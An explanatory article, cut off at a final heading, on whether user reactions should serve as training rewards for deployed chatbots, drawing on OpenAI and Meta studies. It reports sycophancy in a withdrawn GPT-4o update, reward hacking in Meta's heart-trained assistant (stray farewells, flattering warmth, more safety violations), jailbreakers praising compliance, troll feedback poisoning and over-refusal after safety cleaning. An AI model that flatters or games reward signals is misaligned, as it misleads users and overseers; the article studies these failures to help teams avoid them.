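# User feedback as a training reward in deployed generative AI products: when to use it and when it misleads

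## How user feedback reaches a model

User feedback is any rating, reaction or behaviour by users that a product's maker treats as evidence about the product's responses. Companies that run chatbots, coding assistants and image generators collect a lot of it. Some of it is explicit, meaning that users give it on purpose, such as a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a choice between two answers. The rest is implicit, meaning that the company infers it from what users do, such as keeping an edit or sending an annoyed follow-up.

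When a user clicks thumbs-down, the company can train the next version of its model to get fewer of those ratings, or it can have an employee read the conversation and fix what went wrong. These uses carry different risks, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how companies train chatbots.

### From raw text to a chatbot

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. At this stage it can do little besides continue a text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages, gives an example. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model, continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and the fact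 that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, which had also gone through the later stages, answered in two sentences.

Those later stages are called post-training. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, described its own sequence in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The first step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. The next is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt and each response is given reward signals, which are numerical ratings of its quality. Training then makes the model more likely to write the higher-rated responses and less likely to write the lower-rated ones.

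One stage trains the model on example answers, which show it exactly which words to produce. The other uses a reward, which is assigned to a whole response after the model has written it, so nobody has to supply the right answer. Training then makes whatever earned the reward more common, regardless of why it earned it.

OpenAI says its rewards try to capture whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the company's written rules, and liked by users. A flattering but wrong answer may score well with users and badly on correctness, so the relative weights of these criteria determine whether training encourages or discourages such answers. A program can check some of the criteria, for example by comparing a sum with the known result or running code against tests, but it has no comparable way to check whether a user liked a reply. Lambert places most of the current innovation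 in post-training in the area of program-checked rewards.

The written rules are a behaviour standard, a document in which a company sets out how its model should act. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that it combines hard rules that no user can override with defaults that a user can change, including truthfulness and the avoidance of sycophancy. Sycophancy means agreeing with, praising or validating a user beyond what the facts or the merits support. Staff train models towards the document and test them against it, and they usually write it up to three months ahead of what the models do. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that production models do not yet fully reflect it. Even so, a written standard lets a team judge a response bad when users are happy with it.

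### The reward model and the policy penalty

During reinforcement learning, the model writes new responses that no user has rated. Teams therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict how users would judge or react to each response, and they use its prediction as the reward.

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta built several of these for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main one learns from pairs. An annotator, a person whom the company pays to rate responses under written guidelines, picks the better of two responses to the same conversation. The reward model gives each response a score r, and training adjusts it to make this quantity small:

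−log σ( r(chosen response) − r(rejected response) )

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If the two scores are equal, the reward model in effect predicts a 50% chance that the annotator prefers the first response. If the first response scores one point higher, that chance is about 73%, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. Meta's models of user reactions are simpler. Each takes a conversation and a response and estimates the probability that the user does one of five things: continues within ten minutes, adds a heart, taps thumbs-up, taps thumbs-down or writes a comment.

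A prediction of approval is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing the team cares about, and it will be wrong in places. Long training against it tends to find those places. Teams therefore add a policy penalty ("policy" is the field's word for the model under training), which makes it costly to move far from a reference model:

objective = average reward − β × distance from the reference model

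The distance is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which depends on how much more probable the trained model's responses are under that model than under the reference model. A response that has become ten times as probable contributes the natural logarithm of ten, about 2.3, and the penalty is the divergence multiplied by β. In the method that Nie and colleagues describe, the reference is a running average of the starting model and later checkpoints, so it changes slowly during training. The penalty limits how far a faulty reward can move the model from the reference, but a high β also limits good changes.

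Before release, a team tests the model with offline evaluations and A/B tests. An offline evaluation runs the model on a fixed set of prompts, without live users. OpenAI has sets for mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and treats the scores as a proxy for usefulness. An A/B test randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares how the two groups behave. Nie and colleagues report that Meta's team typically sent 10% of traffic to each version and compared them over a week. Staff can repeat an offline evaluation whenever they like, and can include questions with known answers. An A/B test involves people with real needs, but it records only their behaviour.

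### Paid annotators and users

According to Lambert, annotators follow detailed instructions that the company and its data vendor agree on, covering corner cases and priorities, and a smaller contract, worth around $500,000, might deliver weekly batches for six weeks. At Meta, annotators saw the character's description, the conversation so far and the latest responses. They ranked the responses by how engaging they were, rewrote poor ones and answered set questions, always including whether the model had refused without good reason and whether it had used a stock phrase.

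Unlike annotators, users have no instructions for rating responses, and they do it only when they feel like it. They usually see a single answer, with nothing to compare it with. But they know what the question was for, and may find out a week later whether the advice worked. An annotator can compare two answers side by side and, if the guidelines allow the time, look up the facts, but knows only what the conversation reveals about the user's situation.

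Paid judgement is noisy too. Nie and colleagues had three annotators assess the same pairs of responses. Trained reward models that score one response at a time agreed with a randomly picked annotator 59% to 60% of the time, hardly more than an untrained model's 59%. On the pairs where all three annotators agreed, training raised accuracy from about 67% to 71%. The annotators were judging how engaging a response was, which is a matter of taste, and they may agree more on questions of fact. Paying annotators doesn't remove their liking for flattery either. Lambert counts sycophancy among the biases that come from people themselves and that labelling criteria often fail to cover.

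Using annotators mainly gives a company control over its feedback data, because it can choose the prompts, rewrite the guidelines and throw out a bad batch. Meta's team made annotator preferences its primary reward for this reason, after finding that user signals stayed noisy despite extensive filtering.

### One thumbs-down, five routes

Suppose a salaried employee asks a chatbot whether she can deduct her spare room as a home office on her tax return, and it wrongly says yes. Her accountant corrects the mistake, and she returns to the chat and taps thumbs-down. The company's log records the conversation, the response she rated and her click, but not her reason. The click can enter the product in five places, which differ in optimisation pressure, meaning how hard they push the model towards whatever improves its ratings.

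The most direct use of feedback is as a reward. Log entries become training data for a reward model that predicts whether users will give a response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and these predictions are used to score new responses during reinforcement learning. OpenAI added a signal of this kind to the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a paper from Meta, describes the same approach using heart reactions. Its framework can also use thumbs ratings, the mood of the user's next message or whether the user returns the next day.

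The chatbot learns nothing about tax law from the thumbs-down. The reward model has learned only that a response like this one, in a conversation like this one, displeased someone. The chatbot can raise its score by getting the law right, but it may also raise it by using a warmer tone or by hedging so heavily that the answer can't be shown to be wrong. Another employee receives the correct "no", dislikes it and taps the same button. Training optimizes for the ratings themselves, so tax answers improve only to the extent that users' ratings reflect whether the answers are legally correct.

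A team can instead use feedback to filter training examples. A crude filter drops any response that drew a thumbs-down. Meta uses rejection sampling, which takes a prompt from real traffic, has a model write several responses, scores them all and keeps the best one if it clears a threshold. The kept responses become example answers for the next round of fine-tuning. Nie and colleagues used their predictions of thumbs-up and continued chat this way, as extra scores in the ranking, because they judged them unsuitable as a direct reward. One of their reasons closely fits the tax case. Users often skip the thumbs-up on an early clarifying question and react to the concrete answer at the end, so a model that predicts thumbs-up scores a wordy answer above "Are you employed or self-employed?", even though that question was the right response.

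The employee's own click would count for little in that system. In the published formula, the thumbs-up predictor learns from a 1 when the user taps thumbs-up and a 0 otherwise, so it treats her complaint the same as no feedback. The filter still favours responses that look likely to please, which leaves some pressure towards earning a thumbs-up. That pressure is weaker than in reinforcement learning because the filter can only choose among responses that a model already writes, while a direct reward can gradually move the model towards new ones.

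The third place is the release test. OpenAI runs A/B tests with a small number of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns in aggregate. If the employee is in the test, her click changes a percentage slightly, and nobody needs to open the conversation. Another employee who got the same wrong answer and never spoke to an accountant may well have tapped thumbs-up, which would count as a success in the test.

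A single test of this kind is used to accept or reject a finished model, not to train it. But a team that keeps the winner at every release is still slowly selecting for whatever the test measures. Nie and colleagues describe their programme as hill climbing on engagement, meaning how much people use the product. Seven of the eight versions they deployed after launch showed gains over the baseline.

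When the click is used as a fault report, a member of staff reads the conversation, looks up the rule, finds the error and decides what to do about it. The team might write correct examples, or add home-office questions to the offline evaluation so that it notices if the mistake returns. Meta's team did roughly this when it found in live traffic that its characters were answering Hindi speakers in English. Engineers built training examples from the failures and collected extra annotator comparisons, because the reward model had also become biased towards English. On a hard test set, the share of wrong-language replies fell from 75% to 1.5%. In such a case, the team trains the model towards the corrected behaviour and uses the complaint only to find the fault. The drawback is labour, since staff can read only a small fraction of what users send. Reports can also expose gaps in the behaviour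 standard, and OpenAI lists public feedback among the regular causes of changes to the Model Spec.

Lastly, the click can change a setting for one user. The product might ask the employee what went wrong, store a note that she is salaried and wants official sources on tax, and give the model that note the next time she asks. The model isn't trained on her feedback, and other users' answers don't change. In its first statement on the withdrawn update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI pointed to custom instructions, which already worked this way, and promised real-time feedback that would directly affect a user's own chats. A stored profile can still bias the answers. OpenAI reported that memory of past chats had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

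A company can use the same click in several of these places at once, but some combinations work badly. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) proposed that developers document both the performance metrics inside the reward signal and the oversight metrics that they monitor but keep out of it. Its worked example was BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022, which let users flag bad replies and used those flags in later updates. Once a team has trained a model to draw fewer thumbs-down, the thumbs-down count is a performance metric. A lower count in the A/B test is then poor evidence that the tax answers got better, because the training was meant to lower it. To check the answers, the team needs a measure that was not used in training, such as a set of tax questions with answers that an accountant has checked.

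## Choosing which feedback to collect and trust

Companies can collect many signals besides the thumbs-down, but users seldom state an opinion, and their other behaviour is harder to interpret. According to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, users put a heart on about 0.1% of the messages they get from Meta's AI assistant. Users of BlenderBot 3 gave feedback more often. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed about 227,000 of its conversations and found that 31% of users had left a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. But each rating appeared on only a little over 2% of the bot's messages, and people trying out a research chatbot may be more willing to rate it than customers trying to get something done.

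Users' follow-up messages are a larger source of feedback. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a language model sort 10,000 of these messages from WildChat, a public collection of chat logs that users shared in return for free access to GPT models. About 82% expressed no opinion of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Copied answers are another source, but Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* that people copy facts they want to keep and rarely copy casual conversation, even when they enjoyed it.

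| Signal | What it measures | How common it is | What biases it | How a model could score better without being better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | The user's verdict on one answer, just after reading it | Just over 2% of BlenderBot 3's messages for each thumb | Few users vote, and voters can't mark errors they don't notice | Easily, by flattering the user or sounding certain |
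| Emoji reactions | Warmth towards a message | Hearts on about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages | Hearts cluster in emotional chat, personal writing and goodbyes | Easily, by being affectionate |
| Choice between two answers | Which answer the user prefers | As often as the product shows a pair | Users may choose by length or layout without reading both | Fairly easily, by looking more thorough |
| Regenerating or rephrasing | That the answer missed what the user wanted | Frequent in long conversations, though counts depend on the method of detection | Users also rephrase because their own request was unclear, or regenerate for variety | Fairly easily, by covering every possible reading of the request |
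| Tone of the next message | Satisfaction or annoyance | 17% negative and 1% positive in WildChat | Most users just move on, and some scold correct refusals | Easily, by agreeing and never refusing |
| Copying or keeping the output | That the user found the output worth reusing | Common for facts, rare in open conversation | The type of task matters as much as the quality | Moderately easily, for example by suggesting only trivial code edits that programmers will keep |
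| Later return | That the user still wants the product | One value for every user | Habit, price, holidays and the lack of an alternative | Moderately easily, by encouraging dependence |
| Delayed survey | Whether the answer worked in practice | Depends on how many users the team asks and how many reply | Poor memory, and replies mainly from people with strong views | With difficulty, though confident advice that nobody can check may still score well |

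### Checks on a candidate signal

Meta's team looked for a signal that was plentiful, easy to read as positive or negative, and correlated with long-term satisfaction. A signal should also depend on the response itself and be hard to game.

Volume is the simplest of these to check. If users heart 0.1% of responses, a team needs about 100 million responses to collect 100,000 hearts. Rare feedback also makes A/B tests noisier. If two identical versions each produce a million responses, each will receive around 1,000 hearts, and chance alone will make the totals differ by more than 9% in about one test out of twenty. The noise is worse if a few users leave many of the hearts.

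A team can check what a feedback signal means by asking other people to judge the same responses. Xu and colleagues had three paid raters assess messages that BlenderBot 3 had sent to users. The raters called 89.7% of the messages with a thumbs-up good, compared with 82.5% of those without feedback, so a thumbs-up added little information. Complaints added much more when users gave a specific reason. The raters approved of only 38% of the messages that users had called off topic and 53% of those they had called nonsensical, compared with 70.5% where the user had picked "other" as the reason. Asking users why they are unhappy therefore makes a thumbs-down more useful.

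The team has to check feedback against the outcome it wants. Meta compared reactions with retention, the share of users still active after a set time, and hearts had the strongest positive link. For a tax assistant, it would be better to compare feedback with an accountant's grades, separately for each kind of question. Correlations across users can mislead, because friendly people may both leave more hearts and return more often, regardless of answer quality.

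Retention is also a poor measure of the quality of individual responses. A user who gets 40 answers on Monday and comes back on Tuesday gives one piece of evidence about all 40, and she may have come back only because she had another tax question. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* warns that such signals can be much harder to model. They are more useful in an A/B test than as a reward, because random assignment balances the other reasons for returning across the two groups.

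To find how a model might game a signal, a team can start with the easiest way to earn it. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) compared versions of a chatbot that favoured different signals. Versions that aimed for a reply or a longer conversation tended to write more controversial or unfriendly messages than the baseline. The version that aimed for a reply wrote the most controversial messages, possibly because people answer provocation. Versions that also aimed for positive or joyful sentiment tended to write fewer controversial and unfriendly messages. A team can look for such effects by training a trial model on the signal and reading its output. Meta's researchers admit that they often choose a signal based on "vibes" at first and verify the choice later by examining what the signal produced.

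### When a few conversations supply most of the reactions

Suppose that 10% of a product's traffic is emotional chat, and that users there react ten times as often as everyone else. Out of a million responses, 100,000 belong to emotional chat. If 1% of them earn a heart, that makes 1,000 hearts. The other 900,000 responses earn hearts at a rate of 0.1%, which adds 900. Emotional chat therefore supplies 1,000 of the 1,900 hearts, or 53%. In general, if one kind of conversation makes up a share p of the traffic and its users react k times as often as the rest:

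share of reactions = (p × k) / (p × k + 1 − p)

This is selection bias, because the responses that draw feedback differ systematically from those that don't. A reward model trained on these hearts learns which answers are popular mainly from emotional chat, so it may associate warmth with hearts and reward warmth in tax answers too.

The team can correct the mix by counting each heart from emotional chat as a tenth of a heart. The 1,000 hearts then count as 100, against 900 from elsewhere, so emotional chat supplies 10% of the evidence, matching its share of traffic. But this doesn't explain why users react so often in emotional chat. They may like the answers more, or they may just be more inclined to tap hearts.

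Wang and colleagues treat this as a problem of two unknowns. A user copies an answer only if she likes it and is also inclined to copy. A copying rate of 1% could mean that half the answers please users and 2% of the pleased users copy, or that a tenth of the answers please and 10% of the pleased users copy. The log looks the same in both cases. If q is the probability that a user likes an answer and a is the probability that a user who likes it will copy it, then

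probability of dislike, given no copy = (1 − q) / (1 − q × a)

Suppose half of users like an answer, and only those users ever copy it. If 90% of them do, a user who doesn't copy has a 91% chance of disliking the answer. If only 2% do, that chance is 50.5%, so a missing copy is almost no evidence of dislike. ImplicitRM, the method Wang and colleagues propose, trains one predictor for liking and another for the inclination to act, and uses both to decide how much each missing copy should count as dislike.

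The researchers tested ImplicitRM on public datasets with known ratings, hiding the ratings and simulating which answers users would copy. On one dataset, UltraFeedback, a reward model that treated every missing copy as dislike accounted for 15% of the variation in the true ratings, while ImplicitRM accounted for 52%. The gain is large, but the researchers set the copying behaviour themselves. Their proof that the method removes the bias assumes that it estimates the hidden probabilities correctly, which a company can't confirm from its logs. They also assume that a copy always means approval, although users misclick, and some presumably copy a bad answer to show a colleague. In the sparsest simulation, users reacted to 10% of the answers they liked, which is probably a far larger share than receive hearts at Meta.

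### What researchers found in real chat logs

Estimates of how much feedback chat logs contain vary widely. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) hand-labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, the latter collected from a site where visitors compare chatbots. In the WildChat conversations, 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth turn onwards contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. Peng and colleagues found an opinion in only 18% of WildChat follow-ups.

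Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions. Liu and colleagues count rephrased requests and requests for information the answer left out as negative feedback. Peng and colleagues, who needed more positive examples, treat a relevant follow-up question as a mild sign of approval. A message such as "Could you say more about the second option?" could therefore be labelled negative in one dataset and positive in the other. Automatic detection also adds error. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, found only 36% of the messages containing feedback when Liu and colleagues tested it on the fully labelled conversations.

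Praise can also mislead. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, the requests that led to praise were of lower quality than random ones. Liu and colleagues read them and found many users who were trying to jailbreak the model (get it to break its safety rules) and who praised it when it complied.

Peng and colleagues found the reverse problem: users scolded the model for correctly refusing harmful requests. They had a language model re-examine the complaints, and it corrected just 572 labels in a dataset of 186,000. The reward model preferred a proper refusal to a harmful answer 90% of the time with the corrections, but only 28.5% without them. But on harmless requests, the corrections reduced how often it preferred the helpful answer to a refusal, from 97% to 72%. A team that cleans its feedback for safety should therefore also check whether it has taught the model to refuse too much.

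Attempts to train on such feedback have had mixed results. Liu and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B to favour the answers users praised and avoid those they criticised. With the LMSYS data, the model's score stayed at 6.09 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short test dialogues, and fell from 26.0 to 21.3 on WildBench, which uses longer requests from real users. They also had a stronger model rewrite the criticised answers to address the complaints, then trained Vicuna on the rewrites. With the WildChat data, Vicuna scored 6.86 on MT-Bench after this training, against 6.38 when trained on answers the stronger model wrote to the same requests without seeing the complaints. On WildBench, training on the rewrites gave the lower score, 23.4 against 28.0.

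Peng and colleagues got better results by training a reward model on their cleaned labels, without paid comparisons of answers. On a test in which the wrong answer has the more attractive style, their model chose correctly 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. On RewardBench, a more general test, it scored 86%, below the best conventional model's 95%. They also found that, for datasets of equal size, feedback from ten times as many users produced a better reward model.

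In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that earlier studies undervalued feedback because those studies relied on AI judges. They first set aside complaints that reflected one person's wishes, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan when the first prompt didn't mention it. Only 47.9% of the complaints applied to everyone asking the same question. The rest should affect only the settings of the user who made them, if they are used at all.

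Models then revised the criticised answers with and without seeing the complaint. In 1,000 real cases, seeing the complaint raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Yet a stronger AI judge, shown both revisions, tended to prefer the one written without the complaint. When only the revision written with the complaint had fixed the problem, the judge picked that revision 34% of the time for Gemini and 54% for Qwen.

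An AI model also decided whether each problem was fixed, and on real conversations its verdicts agreed only weakly with a human check (0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The evidence is firmer for answers in which the researchers had planted errors, where the score was 0.81. There the complaint raised Gemini's success from 86% to 96%, and the judge chose the only corrected answer just 55% of the time. In a smaller sample, telling Qwen only that something was wrong, which is about what a thumbs-down conveys, raised its success from 49% to 60%, while a full explanation raised it to 81%. The models revised single answers and were not retrained, so the gains show that complaints contain useful information but leave open whether a reward can capture it.

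### Trolls, careless raters and BlenderBot 3

Meta's launch paper, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), noted that learning from public conversations would need methods that could withstand adversarial behaviour. Xu and colleagues later classed about a quarter of the conversations as adversarial because a safety filter had flagged more than 5% of their messages. Many of these users still gave honest feedback. Even in adversarial conversations, paid raters approved of 81% of the messages that users had given a thumbs-up and only 36% of those that users had marked off topic. Discarding all feedback from adversarial users would therefore lose useful evidence.

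Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested ways to find bad feedback. They trained a classifier on 200 labelled examples to recognise unsafe messages, and simulated trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. The classifier's error rate was 4% when all users were honest and 31% when half were trolls.

One remedy was to train a model on part of the data, have it predict the remaining labels and drop those that disagreed. This cut the error rate to 19%. Ju and colleagues lowered it to 12% by first discarding every user whose labels disagreed with the predictions too often, then dropping the suspicious labels from the remaining users. Removing every troll label with perfect knowledge would have left it at 8%. Considering each user's record when judging their messages also worked better on a small sample of real BlenderBot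 3 conversations.

When trolls submitted only subtly unsafe messages and marked them all safe, the combined filter raised the error rate from 21% with no filtering to 28%. The data contained no correctly labelled messages of that kind for the filter to learn from, so it may have removed honest labels instead of the trolls' labels.

Attackers can poison any feedback channel used for training by submitting misleading ratings. A team can limit the damage by capping how much any one account contributes, judging each account on its whole record, and drawing feedback from many users. It can also train for safety with a separate reward that users' votes don't affect. Meta AI's team relied on such a reward after lightly filtering its heart-reaction data had brought only marginal improvement.

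Labels from trusted, paid raters are another defence, and they improved BlenderBot 3's reward model the most. A model trained on about 94,000 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from users agreed with paid raters on 80.7% of test messages, and removing unreliable users raised this to 82%. A model trained on about 23,000 paid labels reached 88.8%, and one trained on both sources reached 89.2%. The test favoured paid labels because paid raters had also supplied the correct answers. Xu and colleagues trained the chatbot's successor, BlenderBot 3x, using a reward model built from paid labels, user feedback and safety data. Raters judged 94.4% of its responses good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3.

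## Turning reactions into a reward: Meta AI's experiment

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a 2025 paper from Meta, is the most detailed public account of how a company can turn user reactions into a reward. The researchers trained two versions of the Meta AI assistant to earn more heart reactions and tested them on live users against a version trained without hearts. They reported both the gains and the harm.

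### Why the team chose hearts

Before training, the team measured how each reaction was associated with retention using logistic regression, a standard method for relating a yes-or-no outcome to other measurements. The odds of returning are the chance that a user returns divided by the chance that she doesn't. When a user's rate of leaving hearts was 10 percentage points higher, those odds were 1.08 times as high. For the same increase, the odds ratio was 1.05 for thumbs-up and 0.93 for thumbs-down.

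These differences are small. If a user who never leaves hearts has a 50% chance of returning, the regression gives about 52% for a similar user who leaves a heart on every tenth response. For thumbs-up, it gives about 51%. A rate of one in ten responses is a hundred times the average of 0.1%.

The regression shows only a correlation, and even if hearts did cause people to return, the effect would be small. The more heavily trained of Meta's two versions raised the heart rate from 0.1% to 0.128%. At an odds ratio of 1.08 per 10 percentage points, that rise of 0.028 points would improve the odds of returning by about 0.02%. The regression suggests that a heart often comes from a satisfied user, but it gives no reason to expect that a model that collects more hearts will keep more users.

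### From hearts to a score

A random sample of a million conversations would contain roughly 1,000 hearts, and a model could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting that there would be none. Meta's team therefore assembled a million conversations of which 100,000 had a heart, raising the share from 0.1% to 10%. The reward model reads a conversation and a response and gives a probability p that the user will leave a heart. Training adjusts it to make this quantity small:

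−[ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

Here y is 1 if the user left a heart and 0 if she didn't. If she did, the loss is 0.1 for a prediction of 0.9 and 2.3 for a prediction of 0.1.

Because hearts are far more common in the training data than in real traffic, the predictions come out far too high. Anyone who wants real probabilities has to correct for the difference in base rates, which is easiest to do with odds:

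true odds = predicted odds × (odds of a heart in real traffic / odds of a heart in the training data)

The odds of a heart are 0.001/0.999 in real traffic and 0.1/0.9 in the training data, so the multiplier is about 0.009. A prediction of 0.5 means odds of 1, which the correction reduces to 0.009, a true chance of about 0.9%. That response is still about nine times as likely as the average one to get a heart. The correction never changes which of two responses scores higher, so a team can skip it if it only ranks responses, but needs it to read the score as a forecast.

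Reward models usually learn from pairs of responses to the same conversation, but a heart applies to a single response. The researchers worried that a model trained on single responses would struggle to distinguish reactions to the last answer from those caused by an earlier answer or the user's mood. They tested single-response training on a public Anthropic dataset of paired judgements, keeping one response from each pair at random and labelling it 1 if it had won the comparison and 0 if it had lost. The resulting reward model was only 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 examples.

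The trial shows that a reward model can be trained on unpaired responses, but not whether one can be trained without dislikes. Each response labelled 0 in the trial had lost a comparison, so somebody had judged it the worse one. In the heart data, 0 usually means that the user did nothing, which is as ambiguous as the missing copies that Wang and colleagues studied.

The team then tested the reward model on 5,000 conversations that took place after the last training example. Given one random response with a heart and one without, it scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time. But the two responses usually come from different conversations, so a model could do well by recognising the sort of conversation in which people leave hearts. For reinforcement learning, the model has to tell better from worse replies to the same message, which is harder.

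For a more demanding check, the team had ten earlier candidate versions of the chatbot, which Meta had already compared in A/B tests, answer the same 10,000 real prompts, and averaged the predicted scores for each version. These averages correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of heart reactions that each version had produced among live users. Even with only ten versions, the usual 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.80 to 0.99.

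The researchers also found that many of the highest-scoring responses were warm and encouraging, and many were farewells. One was a pep talk in street slang that urged the user to leave the "thug life" behind. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, and it gave refusals lower scores even when refusing was right. The team concluded that the model was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

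### Three versions and what changed

A reward that can't recognise a false statement needs others beside it. Meta kept the two that it already used, for helpfulness and safety, and added the predicted heart with a weight w:

reward = 0.7 × helpfulness + 0.3 × safety + w × predicted heart

The baseline had w = 0, the version the paper calls moderate had 0.1, and the aggressive version had 0.3. Because the reward is a sum, a large enough gain in hearts can offset a loss in helpfulness. The training framework Meta built on, introduced in *The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024), can also impose constraints, which are conditions a response must meet regardless of its other scores.

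| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average predicted heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in hearts from live users | n/a | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

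The heart score's influence on training depends on both its weight and how widely each score varies. Between the baseline and the aggressive version, the average heart score rose by about 0.007 and the helpfulness score fell by 0.25. If training had added up the raw scores, the aggressive version would have received less reward than the baseline. The heart score presumably entered the sum on a larger scale, so another team can't copy the 0.1 weight and expect the same effect.

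The paper reports that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. Percentages don't suit these scores if the helpfulness model learned from pairs in the usual way, because the zero point is then arbitrary and only differences between scores have meaning. The aggressive version scored 0.25 lower than the baseline. By the formula for paired comparisons, this means that an annotator would prefer its response to the baseline's about 44% of the time. For the moderate version, the figure would be about 48%. The aggressive version's loss is real, but smaller than "16%" suggests.

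Safety violations rose by a little over one percentage point in both trained versions. Tripling the weight on hearts did not raise them further, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise came from rewarding hearts and how much was noise.

Most visibly, the trained versions wrote more cheerfully and used more exclamation marks. Response length changed by only 1% in the moderate version and 2% in the aggressive one. Reward models often score long answers higher, and to guard against this, the team had made sure before training that the heart score was only weakly correlated with length (0.10).

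The largest gains in hearts came from role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, which had also supplied most of the hearts in the training data. A team whose users mainly ask about tax should therefore expect a gain of less than 28%, but its model could still pick up the exclamation marks.

### Where the goodbyes came from

The aggressive version tended to say goodbye at odd moments. When a user typed gibberish, it said goodbye and wished her a wonderful day, then said goodbye again when she typed more. The moderate version had a milder form of this tendency. In one sample, it answered a mid-conversation greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat.

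The researchers traced this to the training data. People often close a conversation by putting a heart on the last message. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart, so the reward model correctly learned that a farewell predicts one. In the logs, both the farewell and the heart occurred because a contented user was about to leave. During reinforcement learning, the chatbot can write a farewell even when no contented user is about to leave, and the reward model still gives it a high score.

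This is reward hacking, and it got worse with the higher weight. The paper reports visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version, because the moderate one didn't repeat itself in this way. But "bye" became nearly three times as common in the moderate version too, and both trained versions ended their responses with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline. In one of the paper's examples, a user says she is having a bad day. The baseline offers to listen and asks what is on her mind. The response with the higher heart score leaves out the question, adds that tough times are temporary and lists resources. A user may well find that response kind, even though it closes a conversation she might have needed.

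The goodbyes can't account for most of the extra hearts. About 2% more of the aggressive version's responses contained "bye" than the baseline's. Even if those responses drew hearts at twice the average rate, they would account for only two or three points of the 28% rise. The rest must have come from other changes, most likely the warmer tone. Removing the goodbyes would fix the most ridiculous behavior but leave the chatbot nearly as far from the baseline as before.

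Checking the data for a link between hearts and farewells could have caught the fault earlier. The team had checked for a link with length because length is a known problem, but they had no similar reason to check farewells. The researchers say this difficulty comes with user feedback, since users determine which responses the reward favours and researchers have to find out afterwards. They did so by using a sentiment classifier and reading samples, which they admit doesn't scale.

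### Redoing the significance test

The live test sent at least a million prompts to each version. The paper's appendix works with exactly a million each and a baseline heart rate of 0.1%, which gives about 1,000 hearts for the baseline, 1,097 for the moderate version and 1,280 for the aggressive one. If every prompt is independent of the others, the gap that chance typically produces between two versions (the standard error) is close to the square root of their combined hearts:

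moderate: √(1,000 + 1,097) ≈ 46, and 97 / 46 ≈ 2.1

aggressive: √(1,000 + 1,280) ≈ 48, and 280 / 48 ≈ 5.9

By convention, a ratio above 1.96 counts as statistically significant, because chance alone would produce one that high in fewer than one test in twenty. The moderate version just passes, since chance would produce a gap this large 3.4% of the time. For the aggressive version, the probability is about four in a billion. The 95% interval for the increase runs from 0.7% to 18.7% for the moderate version and from about 19% to 37% for the aggressive one.

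However, Meta assigned users, not individual prompts, to the versions, and each user may have sent many prompts. Someone who likes leaving hearts can add several to the same group's total, which makes the totals vary more than the formula allows.

Even slight bunching matters for the moderate version. Suppose that nine out of ten users who left any hearts left one, and the tenth left two. The ratio then falls from 2.1 to 1.95, just short of the threshold. If they all left two, it falls to 1.5, and chance would produce such a gap in about 13% of tests. The aggressive version's result would stay above the threshold until each of these users left about nine hearts. So the 28% is solid evidence of an increase, while the 9.7% is weak evidence on its own. The moderate version probably received more hearts, since a stronger version of the same training had a larger effect, but the size of its gain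 is very uncertain.

The standard remedy is to compute one total per user and measure how much those totals vary. Nie and colleagues did this in the A/B tests of Meta's AI characters.

### How far to trust a score that predicts hearts

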